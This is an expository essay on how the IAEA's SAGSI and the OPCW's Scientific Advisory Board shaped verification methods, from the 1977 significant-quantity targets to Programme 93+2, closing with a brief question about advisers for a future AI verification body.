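# Scientific advisory bodies in arms control verification: SAGSI at the IAEA, the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board, and the case for one in AI

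## How verification bodies change their methods, and where expert advice enters

A verification body is an international organisation that checks whether states keep an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, founded in 1957, checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance with the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Both have standing groups of outside experts to advise them. The IAEA has had the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI) since 1975. According to the IAEA's *SAGSI on Nucleus*, the group has up to 20 members, who advise the Director General on technical matters and hold two plenary meetings a year. The OPCW's treaty requires it to have a Scientific Advisory Board (SAB), which has 25 members.

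Neither SAGSI nor the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board can itself change how inspectors work. Someone else has to act on the advice first, and who that is depends on where the relevant rule is written down.

### What the two bodies verify, and who decides

Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material, chiefly uranium and plutonium, to weapons. Their main legal basis is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Each such state concludes an agreement with the IAEA, normally based on the model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

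Much of the work resembles an audit. The state keeps accounts of the material in each part of each plant and reports them. Opening stock plus what came in, minus what went out, gives the book figure, which is the amount that should be there. The operator measures what is there. Inspectors check the books, take their own measurements and send samples to laboratories. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone moved material between visits. The difference between the book figure and the measured stock is called "material unaccounted for", and the inspectors must judge whether ordinary measurement error explains it.

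States decide IAEA policy in two bodies, the General Conference of all members and the smaller Board of Governors. The Board matters more for safeguards because it approves the model agreements and rules on whether a state has broken its own agreement. The Director General leads the permanent staff, or Secretariat, which plans and carries out the inspections.

The OPCW works under one treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. Parties declare their weapons, relevant chemicals and the plants that handle them, and inspectors check the declarations. The treaty's Schedules list the chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. *Article VIII* makes the Conference of the States Parties, in which every party has one vote, the principal organ. An Executive Council of 41 elected states supervises the Secretariat between sessions. The Conference appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable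 once.

### Three layers at which a method can sit

A method change is a change in how a verification body plans, carries out or evaluates inspections. The rule being changed may be in a treaty, in a decision states have made under it, or in the Secretariat's working documents.

| Layer | Nuclear example | Chemical example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | Additional Protocol | Rules for challenge inspections | IAEA: the Agency and each state, one by one. OPCW: the parties, if none votes against |
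| Decision by states | Deadline for sending in the design of a new plant | The Schedules | IAEA: the Board, then an exchange of letters with each state. OPCW: the Council and the parties, or the Conference |
| Internal criteria and procedures | Safeguards Criteria | Technical evaluation of chemicals for states | The director general and staff |

Treaty text is the slowest to change, for different reasons at the IAEA and the OPCW. Under the 1972 model safeguards agreement, an amendment needs the consent of both the IAEA and the state, so the IAEA has to negotiate any new right of inspection with one state after another. When it wanted more information and wider access than its agreements gave it, its Board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, and each state then had to conclude its own. By 30 June 2025, 28 years later, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 had additional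 protocols, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a single text for all parties, and any one of them can veto an amendment. Under Article XV, an amendment passes only if a majority of all parties votes for it and none votes against, and it takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. The detailed rules for challenge inspections, which one party can demand on another's territory, can be changed only through this procedure.

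Decisions by states are easier, though not always quick. Each safeguards agreement has "subsidiary arrangements" that spell out its procedures, and the IAEA and the state can change these without amending the agreement. Under the old wording, a state had to send preliminary design information on a new plant 180 days before nuclear material went in, by which time the plant would be largely built. In 1992 the Board approved the Director General's proposal to make the information due when the state decided to build (IAEA 2022, *Safeguards Glossary*). The IAEA then put the change into effect through exchanges of letters with individual states. It was one of several measures to strengthen safeguards that the Board approved between 1991 and 1993 (IAEA 2013).

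Such a decision can take many years to carry out fully. The original "small quantities protocol" suspends most safeguards procedures for states with very little nuclear material. In 2005 the Board declared it a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a stricter text, but the IAEA still listed 15 states under the original protocol in its account of safeguards in 2024.

The Schedules are a borderline case. They are in an annex to the Convention and so are legally part of the treaty, but the drafters gave them, and other technical provisions in the annexes, a simpler procedure for changes. After receiving a state's proposal, the Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it, and the Executive Council has 90 days from the same date to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within a further 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the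 matter goes to the Conference, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, so no single state can veto the change.

States did not change the Schedules until November 2019, when they adopted two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. The three countries submitted their proposal on 16 October 2018. The Director-General's evaluation of it, cited in the OPCW decision that followed, is dated 14 December, 59 days later. China Daily quoted the Director-General, Fernando Arias, as saying that this was the first update of the Annex on Chemicals, the part of the Convention that contains the Schedules.

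The Secretariat's own documents set out most day-to-day methods. The Safeguards Criteria, which the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995, specify which checks inspectors should make at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly. States do not have to ratify new versions. The Chemical Weapons Convention tasks the OPCW Secretariat with technical evaluations for states, including evaluations of chemicals on and off the Schedules, but Article VIII prescribes no method for them. The Director-General, who is responsible for the Secretariat's organisation and functioning, can decide how staff carry them out. However, OPCW staff probably have less freedom than IAEA staff, because the Convention's annexes contain many inspection rules and the Executive Council must approve the verification arrangements that the Secretariat negotiates with individual states.

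An expert group that advises a director general therefore has its most direct influence in the internal layer, where the director general can act on the advice. At higher layers, governments have to be persuaded.

### Why ask outsiders

Expert advice is needed partly because treaty language leaves technical questions open. The 1972 model safeguards agreement states the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but that statement doesn't specify a number of days or kilograms. Inspectors need both to plan a visit. The IAEA now defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making one explosive device cannot be excluded, and it uses 8 kilograms for plutonium. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) point out in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's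 Verification Mechanism* that even the word "safeguards" is not defined in the IAEA's Statute, the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the safeguards agreements.

Technology also changes faster than treaties, as the drafters of both systems expected. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement obliges the agency to take full account of technological developments in safeguards and to re-examine what it knows of a plant's design as techniques improve. The OPCW must consider measures to make use of scientific advances in its verification work. Neither requirement specifies who should track these developments. New applications of nuclear technology also place new demands on verification, according to the World Nuclear News article *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*.

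The staff may lack the necessary knowledge. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to keep its staff to the minimum necessary, so it cannot employ a specialist in every branch of chemistry. The IAEA faced this difficulty at large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel. If such a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements carry an error of one percent, its accounts are uncertain by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, and even careful auditing will not reveal the loss of one. Carlson and colleagues describe how groups of states worked with the IAEA on guidelines for these plants, where accountancy alone was not enough.

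Staff can also be too close to their own methods to judge them impartially. By the early 1980s the IAEA Secretariat had written the standard for judging whether its inspections met their goals, and then applied that standard itself. This was not improper, but it is a reason to want a second opinion from people who did not design the system.

Internal changes to methods can also cause distrust, because states that accept inspectors want to know that the rules will not tighten without their consent. The Secretariat first used the term "state-level concept", meaning safeguards planned for a state as a whole instead of facility by facility, in its report for 2004. Ten years later the IAEA (2014) was still reassuring governments that the practice brought no additional rights or obligations, and that it would develop its plans through uniform processes and without discrimination. The Secretariat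 considered this a matter of implementation, but some states suspected that it went further. Respected outsiders can help reduce such distrust by examining the change, provided that states know what they concluded.

A standing group is not the only way to get expert advice. The IAEA has also convened temporary expert groups on particular problems and drawn on technical support programmes run by member states. Outside experts also pose a difficulty, because they have nationalities and often government careers. The IAEA's Director General chooses SAGSI's members with the consent of their governments. SAB members serve in their individual capacity, but the OPCW's Director-General appoints them in consultation with states, which may submit lists of candidates. These arrangements probably make the advice easier for governments to accept, but they also give governments some say over who gives it.

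### Four kinds of work, and a test of influence

An advisory body can turn a treaty term such as "significant quantities" into something an inspector can measure. It can review whether an existing or proposed method finds what it should at a reasonable cost. It can point out new technology that might defeat or improve current inspections. It can also help persuade states to accept a change that the staff could have designed alone.

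These jobs conflict. A frank review of a weak method is easier in private, because a published list of gaps could help a state that meant to cheat. But it is harder to win governments' acceptance in private, because advice they have not read is unlikely to reassure them. SAGSI advises in confidence, whereas the SAB publishes much of its work. Choosing members involves a similar conflict. The best person to interpret a technical term may come from one of the few countries with a large industry, but a panel drawn only from those countries will not reassure the rest.

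The influence of advisory bodies is easy to overrate because they discuss nearly everything their organisations do, so almost any reform will have appeared on an agenda. Advice counts as influential only if there is an identifiable recommendation, a later change in a rule or practice, and documentary evidence connecting the two.

Carlson and colleagues give clearer evidence of SAGSI's influence on some IAEA methods than on others. They write that SAGSI provided the guidance for the figures behind significant quantities and for the time within which inspectors should detect a diversion. This links its advice to specific parameters that the IAEA went on to use, although the original papers would be firmer evidence. They also write that the IAEA worked closely with member states and SAGSI on the proposals that led to the Additional Protocol. SAGSI evidently took part, but the statement does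 not identify any measure that exists because of it. Similarly, the OPCW's short leaflet *The Scientific Advisory Board* (2015) lists "New Approaches to Verification" among the subjects of recent advice, but this does not show whether inspectors later did anything new.

The test is harder for SAGSI to pass than for the SAB. When advice is confidential, the document connecting it to a change may well exist without being public, so a missing path at the IAEA is weaker evidence of failure than a missing path at the OPCW. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea provide some of the missing evidence, but they helped to shape the system they describe and rely in part on their own recollections. The test also misses advice against a bad idea, because there is no adopted change to trace. Even a documented path does not show that the change depended on the advice. The test is still a better guide than the number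 of meetings or reports.

No international organisation yet checks compliance with an agreement on AI. If states create one, someone will have to turn the treaty's terms into quantities its inspectors can measure, in a field that changes much faster than nuclear engineering or chemistry. Would such an organisation need a standing group of outside scientific advisers? If so, who should serve on it, who should read its reports, and which methods should staff be free to change on its advice?

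## 1975 to 1990: SAGSI turns treaty words into inspection targets

By 1975 the IAEA had a model agreement for inspecting all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful programme, but little experience of applying it. Earlier agreements covered particular items, such as one reactor and its fuel. Under the new ones, inspectors had to follow material through a whole chain of plants and treat dozens of countries alike, using a text that left its key terms undefined. John Carlson, an Australian safeguards official, writes in *SAGSI* that the Director General set up the group in 1975 to ensure that the IAEA interpreted and applied the new system effectively and without discrimination. Carlson chaired SAGSI from 2001 to 2006, so his account is well informed but not detached.

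### Independent experts with government jobs

According to Carlson, SAGSI's terms of reference limit it to technical matters. It advises on the objectives of safeguards and the parameters the IAEA uses to pursue them, particularly on whether both remain valid as technical, legal and political circumstances change. It recommends ways to make inspection practices more effective and efficient with the money available. It can also advise on new kinds of verification work involving nuclear material. Carlson adds that SAGSI has a less formal role in building support for the IAEA's proposals among governments and safeguards specialists.

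SAGSI reports to the Director General, who approves its agenda. Much of the agenda consists of technical questions from the Secretariat, whose planning division also organises the group's work. The staff whose methods SAGSI reviews therefore have a large say in what it reviews. SAGSI can also raise subjects itself, and Carlson considers these initiatives highly influential.

Member states nominate candidates, and the Director General chooses among them, looking for recognised safeguards experts and a reasonable balance between regions. Members serve three-year terms, with no fixed limit on renewals. SAGSI began with 10 members and had 17 when Carlson wrote. *The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation* (Floyd, 2014), written while Floyd chaired the group, gives a maximum of 20, which is still the limit. A smaller working group meets between the two annual plenaries, sometimes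 for a week or more. Carlson considers these long sessions a particular advantage because IAEA staff seldom get a week away from daily business.

Members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, but they need their governments' consent to serve. Most work in their country's safeguards establishment, where they spend most of the year carrying out government policy. They are likely to keep that policy in mind at SAGSI meetings, and their governments may want them to.

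A declassified American paper from SAGSI's third year shows unusually clearly that the group's US member, an independent adviser to the Director General, was also a channel for US positions. The paper, *Information Regarding Staff's Efforts to Obtain Information on Implementation of International Safeguards* (Gossick, 1978), sent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission a draft plan that several US agencies had written for strengthening IAEA safeguards. One item was to "continue to provide guidance" on American views to the US member of SAGSI, and to support the group's adoption of recommendations consistent with those views. The word "continue" suggests that this guidance was already routine. Another item concerned a guide that the IAEA was drafting on national accounting systems. The agencies agreed on the changes they wanted and planned for the US member, named only as Bennett, to go over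 them with the Secretariat in Vienna, together with an Energy Department official.

American guidance did not dictate SAGSI's conclusions, however. In October 1977 the United States presented its views on safeguards goals to the IAEA, Euratom (the European nuclear community) and six governments, including the Soviet Union's. In May 1978 American planners noted that SAGSI's recent conclusions reflected some but not all of these views.

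SAGSI's connection to governments is also useful. Carlson describes the group as a reality check on what states will accept and have confidence in, which a panel of academics with no official ties could hardly provide. But the connection makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of a SAGSI recommendation is a technical finding and how much is what ten or twenty national safeguards offices were willing to accept.

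### Four numbers

The model agreement calls for the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" and for deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". One of SAGSI's first tasks was to turn these phrases into targets inspectors could plan around. The fullest account of this work comes from a critic of the result, the physicist Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, SAGSI worked on the problem for several years and decided that four things needed numbers: the amount of material, the time allowed for detecting its loss, the probability of detecting it, and the probability of a false alarm.

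Verifying compliance with the treaty leads to false alarms, though the text does not mention them, because every measurement carries some error. Inspectors who treat each small discrepancy as suspicious will catch more diversions but also accuse more honest operators, so someone has to decide how large a discrepancy must be to count as suspicious.

In 1977 SAGSI sent its figures to the IAEA's head of safeguards. It described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and Cochran reports that the IAEA accepted them on those terms.

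The table gives the values for the main materials. The quantities and conversion times come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary. The timeliness goals come from the edition in use in 2005, as Cochran reproduced them, and apply where the IAEA has not concluded that a state is free of undeclared nuclear activities.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb components | Timeliness goal |
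|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

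A significant quantity is larger than a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction, because it includes an allowance for material lost while making the device. The conversion times rest on the pessimistic assumption that the state lacks only the nuclear material and already has the workshops it needs, has practised with substitute metals, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb.

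The timeliness goals roughly follow the conversion times. They call for inspectors to check separated plutonium about once a month, spent fuel four times a year and ordinary reactor fuel once a year. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium metal, however, the goal is much longer than the conversion time. Cochran accepts the IAEA's estimate that turning metal into components takes 7 to 10 days, since by his reckoning Los Alamos needed at most nine days to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. He therefore finds the one-month goal puzzling. He also argues that even detection within the goal would leave too little time for diplomacy, and that limited resources and resistance from states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require.

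Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, cite an IAEA official's paper to report that SAGSI recommended the significant quantities. But they also point out that the IAEA gives a 1967 United Nations document as its source for the 8 and 25 kilograms. The two figures are therefore eight years older than SAGSI, which usually gets the credit for them. SAGSI seems to have taken existing estimates, attached them to the undefined words of the model agreement, added the matching figures for time and probability, and recommended the whole set as a basis for inspection.

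That is a smaller achievement than inventing the numbers, but still the clearest case of influence in SAGSI's early history. The recommendation has a recorded date, the IAEA accepted it, and the parameters were still in the agency's glossary 45 years later. The American plan of 1978 provides some evidence from the time, citing two numbered SAGSI documents for the group's conclusions on safeguards goals.

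The same plan stated that in many cases nobody yet knew what inspection procedures and resources the IAEA would need to meet the criteria under discussion, and it proposed an 18-month study to find out. In January 1978 the IAEA had 64 professional staff available as full-time inspectors.

### What eight kilograms means in a plutonium store

The numbers gave inspectors something specific to check. Bytchkov and Carlson explain in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* that the IAEA reformulated the objective of safeguards as the ability to detect, in time, the diversion of one significant quantity from a facility. The work this requires depends heavily on the size of that quantity.

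Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans, each containing 1 kilogram of plutonium. Opening and measuring every can would be slow and expensive, so the inspectors pick some at random. To divert one significant quantity, the operator has to empty eight cans. How many must the inspectors measure to have a good chance of finding at least one of the eight?

Call the number of cans N, the number the operator must empty d, and the number the inspectors measure n. Any one empty can escapes the sample with a probability of 1 − n/N. All d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If β is the risk of missing the diversion that the inspectors are prepared to run, setting the two equal and solving for n gives

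n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

According to Bytchkov and Carlson, the IAEA's target for plutonium and other directly usable material was a detection probability of 90 percent, so β is 0.1. With d = 8, β^(1/d) is about 0.75 and n is 25. Checking a quarter of the cans is enough because the operator has to leave eight empty and the inspectors need to find only one of them.

Suppose the significant quantity were 1 kilogram. The operator would need to empty only one can, so d is 1 and n is 90. The inspectors would have to measure nearly the whole store, 3.6 times as many cans as before, even though the plutonium, the cans and the instruments are the same. Repeating the exercise every month to meet the timeliness goal would take 1,080 measurements a year instead of 300.

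The detection probability matters just as much. If the inspectors accepted a 50 percent chance of detecting the loss of eight cans, they would need to measure only about eight cans. The IAEA's glossary uses 50 percent as an example for checks on fresh reactor fuel, which is much harder to turn into a bomb.

The example simplifies a real inspection by assuming that the operator empties whole cans and that any measurement will reveal an empty one. A more careful operator could take 80 grams from each of the 100 cans. Every can in the sample would then be short, but only by 8 percent, and the inspectors would need an instrument precise enough to detect the shortfall. A lower significant quantity would therefore require better measurements as well as more of them.

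### Is eight kilograms too much?

Cochran and Paine think the figure is indefensible. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kilograms of plutonium and exploded with a force of about 20 kilotons. They calculate that the same design with 3 kilograms would have produced about one kiloton, and that a more skilful designer could get one kiloton from 1 kilogram. They cite American tests in 1951 that produced roughly this yield, one with 1 to 2 kilograms of plutonium and another with 5 to 6 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. They add that American regulators apply their strictest protection to as little as 2 kilograms of plutonium.

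The IAEA had defended its figures by arguing that only nuclear-weapon states had the sophisticated techniques needed to make a bomb with much less material. Cochran and Paine answer that American designers knew these techniques by the early 1950s, that the essential information has since become public, and that safeguards apply to Japan and Germany as well as to countries with no nuclear industry. They also object to the allowance for manufacturing losses, since a determined state could recover much of the lost material. They argue that the threshold should be well below the amount needed for one bomb because a state can divert material from several plants at once. They propose 1 kilogram for plutonium and 3 kilograms for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, about one-eighth of the IAEA's figures.

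They illustrate the consequences with a small fuel plant that handles 700 kilograms of plutonium a year. About 15 kilograms a year sticks in the equipment, where the operator can measure it only to within 10 percent. The uncertainty takes five years to approach the IAEA's threshold, reaching 7.5 kilograms on a deposit of 75 kilograms. It would exceed a threshold of 1 kilogram within the first year, and the IAEA would then have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out.

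The IAEA had already replied to an earlier version of the report, published in August 1994. Cochran and Paine reprint its two replies, which differ in tone. The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, told the Wall Street Journal that it had known for some time that its figures were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," Kyd said, and the states set the benchmarks. They preferred the higher ones partly because of cost. The IAEA was spending $68 million a year on inspections, and Kyd thought a lower threshold could easily double that.

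Bruno Pellaud, the head of safeguards, was more guarded. He wrote that the IAEA had repeatedly reviewed the values and each time found too little reason to change them, after weighing the physics, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspection. He also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of detecting the loss of any amount, even one smaller than a significant quantity.

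In the store of 100 cans, inspectors who measure 25 cans have a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms. Their chance falls to 69 percent if the operator takes 4 kilograms, 58 percent for 3 kilograms, and 25 percent for 1 kilogram. By Cochran and Paine's figures, 3 kilograms is enough for a crude one-kiloton bomb. Pellaud was therefore right that protection does not vanish below the threshold, but a state that needed only 3 kilograms would have a much better chance of escaping detection than the official 90 percent suggests.

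Other specialists took positions in between. In press reports reprinted with the study, the physicist Richard Garwin recommended 4 kilograms or somewhat less, which in the example would mean measuring 44 cans. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, opposed announcing a lower standard, arguing that terrorists might not be able to build the more efficient designs. He may be right about terrorists, but IAEA safeguards exist to detect diversion by states. An executive of a nuclear fuel company complained that the change would force plants to install new instruments throughout and ruin the economics of the business.

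The critics had the stronger argument on the physics, as the IAEA's own spokesman conceded. That does not make 1 kilogram the right target for inspections, because a target too precise for plants to measure and too expensive for inspectors to meet would constantly produce unresolved discrepancies. But it does mean that the significant quantity partly reflects budget limits, even though its definition refers only to the possibility of making a bomb. The IAEA has kept the value unchanged. Pellaud did not mention who carried out the repeated reviews, so it is unclear whether SAGSI ever advised on a lower one.

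### From targets to reports and inspection rules

According to the American plan that Gossick passed on, the IAEA's Board had too little information until 1977 to judge whether inspectors were meeting their targets. That year the Secretariat wrote its first report on how safeguards had worked, covering 1976, and Bytchkov and Carlson state that it followed SAGSI's recommendations. The report, which became an annual one, concluded that there had been no "diversion of a significant quantity of safeguarded nuclear material" in any of the 41 states where the IAEA had carried out inspections. This conclusion, the part of the report that governments cared about most, used SAGSI's vocabulary.

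The reports also contained criticism. The first described deficiencies in safeguards without naming the states concerned, and the American agencies built their plan around correcting those deficiencies. A confidential annex went only to members of the Board.

The Secretariat needed a way to measure effectiveness before it could report on it, so it developed criteria for each type of plant. The quantity criteria covered whether inspectors had done what was necessary to detect the gradual loss of a significant quantity, and the timeliness criteria covered the checks needed to catch a sudden loss soon enough. Among other requirements, the plant had to take a full physical inventory at least once a year. When inspectors missed a goal, the Secretariat looked for the reason.

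A recurring problem was that inspectors could not adequately verify spent fuel under water. Between 1984 and 1986 they began to use a night-vision device that shows the faint glow such fuel gives off. They also received the neutron collar, an instrument for verifying fresh fuel assemblies. Bytchkov and Carlson attribute these improvements to the yearly evaluation and to cooperation with member states. SAGSI contributed indirectly by helping to design the report that made the shortcomings visible.

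At the end of the 1980s SAGSI moved from targets to the inspections themselves. Carlson writes that it developed guidelines for inspections under the comprehensive agreements in 1988, and for those under the older agreements covering particular items in 1989. The IAEA was writing the Safeguards Criteria, its detailed rules for each type of plant, in the same years, so SAGSI's guidelines may have led to the Criteria. Floyd credits SAGSI with a particularly important role in formulating the Criteria.

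James Larrimore, who drafted much of the Criteria, gives a different account of their origin in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*. He traces them to Jon Jennekens, who took over as head of safeguards in 1987 and wanted inspections to be more consistent across different parts of the world. Jennekens put Dimitri Perricos in charge of a project, with Larrimore as its technical secretary, and the team took three years. Larrimore's account of the work does not mention SAGSI.

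The two versions are compatible. The staff project could have drawn on SAGSI's guidelines without its secretary thinking that worth recording 35 years later, and a chair of SAGSI has some reason to emphasise the group's part. Still, neither Floyd nor Carlson identifies a rule in the Criteria that came from SAGSI. The Criteria did incorporate the significant quantities and detection probabilities, and through these the 1977 advice reached every inspection plan. The 1988 and 1989 guidelines probably influenced the Criteria too, but the evidence is much thinner. SAGSI's review of the Criteria in 2003 and 2004 is better documented.

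### Who may read the advice

SAGSI's reports go only to the Director General and the Secretariat. By long-standing policy, the Secretariat does not share them with the Board or member states. The group's web pages are also open only to the group's members.

For years, the IAEA gave its Board regular outlines of SAGSI's agenda and work. It stopped in 1989 as part of "broader changes" that Carlson does not explain. From then on, governments had no regular official account of the group's work, just as it was producing guidelines for inspections on their territory.

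Carlson has mixed feelings about this. He regrets that so little of SAGSI's work is visible, mainly for reasons of fairness between states. A country with a national in the group learns how safeguards work in practice and where they are weak, an advantage the American planners of 1978 evidently understood. Carlson says membership helped Australia, which is far from Vienna, direct its technical assistance to the right problems and gave it more confidence in the system. Countries without a member get none of these benefits. In late 2004 the IAEA had 138 member states and SAGSI had 17 members, so at most one state in eight had a national in the group.

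Yet Carlson also suspects that the policy of withholding the reports may be "just as well". The Board had become increasingly politicised, and a committee it had set up on safeguards and verification was struggling to make progress. If the Board received SAGSI's reports, delegations could treat a technical suggestion as a position to bargain over. SAGSI's members might then start writing with those delegations in mind, and delegates could quote candid remarks about weaknesses in inspections in their speeches.

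This is a reasonable argument for keeping the full reports private, at least for a time, but a weaker one for withholding the list of subjects. The Board had received outlines before 1989, and Carlson mentions no resulting harm. He suggests that the IAEA consider reviving the practice, which would let every government know what SAGSI was working on without disclosing its advice.

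## 1991 to 2006: SAGSI and the search for undeclared nuclear activities

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement did. Inspectors used them to uncover a large nuclear weapons programme in a country they had been inspecting for years. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) draws largely on the records of the IAEA's Board to reconstruct what the inspectors had missed and how the agency responded.

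At the Tuwaitha research centre, Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. Inspectors checked the material in these facilities but had no routine access to the rest of the site, where Iraqi scientists were separating plutonium and testing enrichment equipment. The larger plants were at other sites that Iraq had not declared. Iraq did not yet have to report some of them, because they were unfinished and the 180-day rule for design information still applied. It had also produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate, which was too impure to fall under the normal reporting rules.

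SAGSI's detection targets did not help inspectors find undeclared nuclear activities. An inspector who measures 25 cans out of 100 chooses them from the operator's list, so a can that is not on the list cannot be picked.

### Why the gap lasted so long

The model agreement gives the IAEA the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. By 1991 SAGSI had existed for 16 years, and its job included advising on whether the objectives of safeguards remained valid. Why had it not got the IAEA to look for undeclared material?

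Richard Hooper, who later ran the IAEA's reform programme, spent two weeks with David Fischer, an agency veteran, trying to find out why inspections had narrowed to declared material. He concluded that "there is no answer, it just is that way". Hooper recounted this in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* (2005), a panel discussion among people who had negotiated and applied the agreements.

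However, the panel did supply much of an explanation. According to Hooper, governments worried about false alarms and found that the best way to limit inspections was to limit the IAEA's money. Staff applied the agreements defensively. They assumed each state's first report was complete, and did not test that assumption until South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. They also expected other governments to tell them about anything hidden. None did so about Iraq, even in the year before the war, when several were intercepting its purchases of centrifuge parts.

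Two of the speakers had worked with SAGSI in its early years. Thomas Shea, then on the IAEA staff, remembered a "negative environment" that kept the group away from political questions, such as whether a plant was larger than the country needed. Carl Bennett, SAGSI's first American member, said the group worked almost exclusively on significant quantities and timely detection for two or three years. Shea also recalled that when staff asked about undeclared activities, the Director General usually answered that these were a matter for national intelligence and that the Secretariat did not need to deal with them.

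That answer probably mattered most. The Director General had to approve the group's agenda, so the group could not easily reopen a question he considered closed, especially as most of its members worked for governments that did not want more intrusive inspections. But the evidence is a few recollections from decades later, and a member may have raised the problem in a confidential report that outsiders never heard about.

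### From SAGSI's advice to Programme 93+2

States and IAEA staff acted before SAGSI did. Rockwood's *Model Additional Protocol* dates the reform's origins to before the discoveries in Iraq. Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive* points to proposals for stronger safeguards that states drafted but did not adopt at a treaty conference in 1990. The Secretariat sent the Board its first proposals in October 1991. In February 1992 the Board approved the earlier deadline for design information and reaffirmed the IAEA's right to conduct "special inspections" beyond routine visits when the agency's information is inadequate.

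The Director General, Hans Blix, did not ask SAGSI to re-examine safeguards as a whole until September 1992. He wanted advice on meeting the new demands and cutting costs without losing effectiveness. The group reported in April 1993.

SAGSI recommended routine environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory analyses the particles one by one for traces of undeclared nuclear work. It also suggested air and water sampling, possibly far from any plant, and systematic analysis of published information, trade reports and information from governments. It proposed relying more on national accounting systems.

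SAGSI also proposed that the IAEA could give up some routine inspections of declared plants if it became better at detecting secret ones. It wanted the agency to study, as a priority, whether a better chance of detecting secret reprocessing would justify dropping the interim checks on spent fuel. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, this partly reflected some members' wish to reduce inspections.

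The IAEA had first used environmental sampling in Iraq, and the technique did not originate with SAGSI. Samples from North Korea had shown that operators there had separated plutonium several times, although they had declared doing so only once. IAEA staff had also suggested borrowing from the new Chemical Weapons Convention two months before SAGSI did, in a proposal to the Board. SAGSI added a specific recommendation to copy the treaty's rules for investigating suspicious sites, including "managed access", which allows a state to shield sensitive information unrelated to the inspection.

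Blix made an exception to SAGSI's confidentiality and sent the Board a summary of the report. Most governors liked the report's general direction, and the United States endorsed all its recommendations. Spain and others regretted that it had no cost estimates. Germany thought that existing agreements probably did not cover most of the new arrangements, and India feared that inspectors would become "police on the prowl". India, Algeria and Mexico rejected the chemical treaty as a model. The Board left it to the Secretariat to turn the recommendations into concrete proposals and set out their legal, financial and political implications.

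The Secretariat responded in November 1993 with Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and two-year deadline. The title of the paper proposing it referred to the "assessment, development and testing of SAGSI's recommendations", which is better evidence of a direct link to SAGSI's advice than the accounts of former members. Carlson and Floyd both say SAGSI played a major part in the programme, but both chaired the group. Bytchkov and Carlson give a similar account, but it is not independent because Carlson co-wrote it. The IAEA made a more modest claim in 1997, describing a set of measures "including those recommended by" SAGSI.

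### Part I and Part II

Hooper managed the programme with six task officers and help from the IAEA's lawyers. They tested sampling in 12 countries and estimated costs. They also mapped the known routes to weapons material and the activities that might reveal each one, and drafted an "expanded declaration" in which states would describe their nuclear work much more fully.

They then had to decide which measures needed states' consent. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Transcript of Interview with Laura Rockwood* (2006), Rockwood, the IAEA lawyer who drafted the Additional Protocol, credits Hooper with the solution. The staff divided the measures into those the IAEA could take under existing agreements, which became Part I, and those that needed new legal authority, which became Part II.

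| | Part I: existing authority | Part II: new authority, as in the 1997 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Published sources and commercial satellite images | Reports on uranium mines, on research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material, and on every building at a nuclear site |
| Access | Places already open to inspectors | Any building at a nuclear site, other places the state lists and, under stricter conditions, places it does not list |
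| Technique | Environmental sampling where inspectors already go, and remote monitoring | Environmental sampling elsewhere |
| Administration | | Multiple-entry visas and simpler approval of inspectors |

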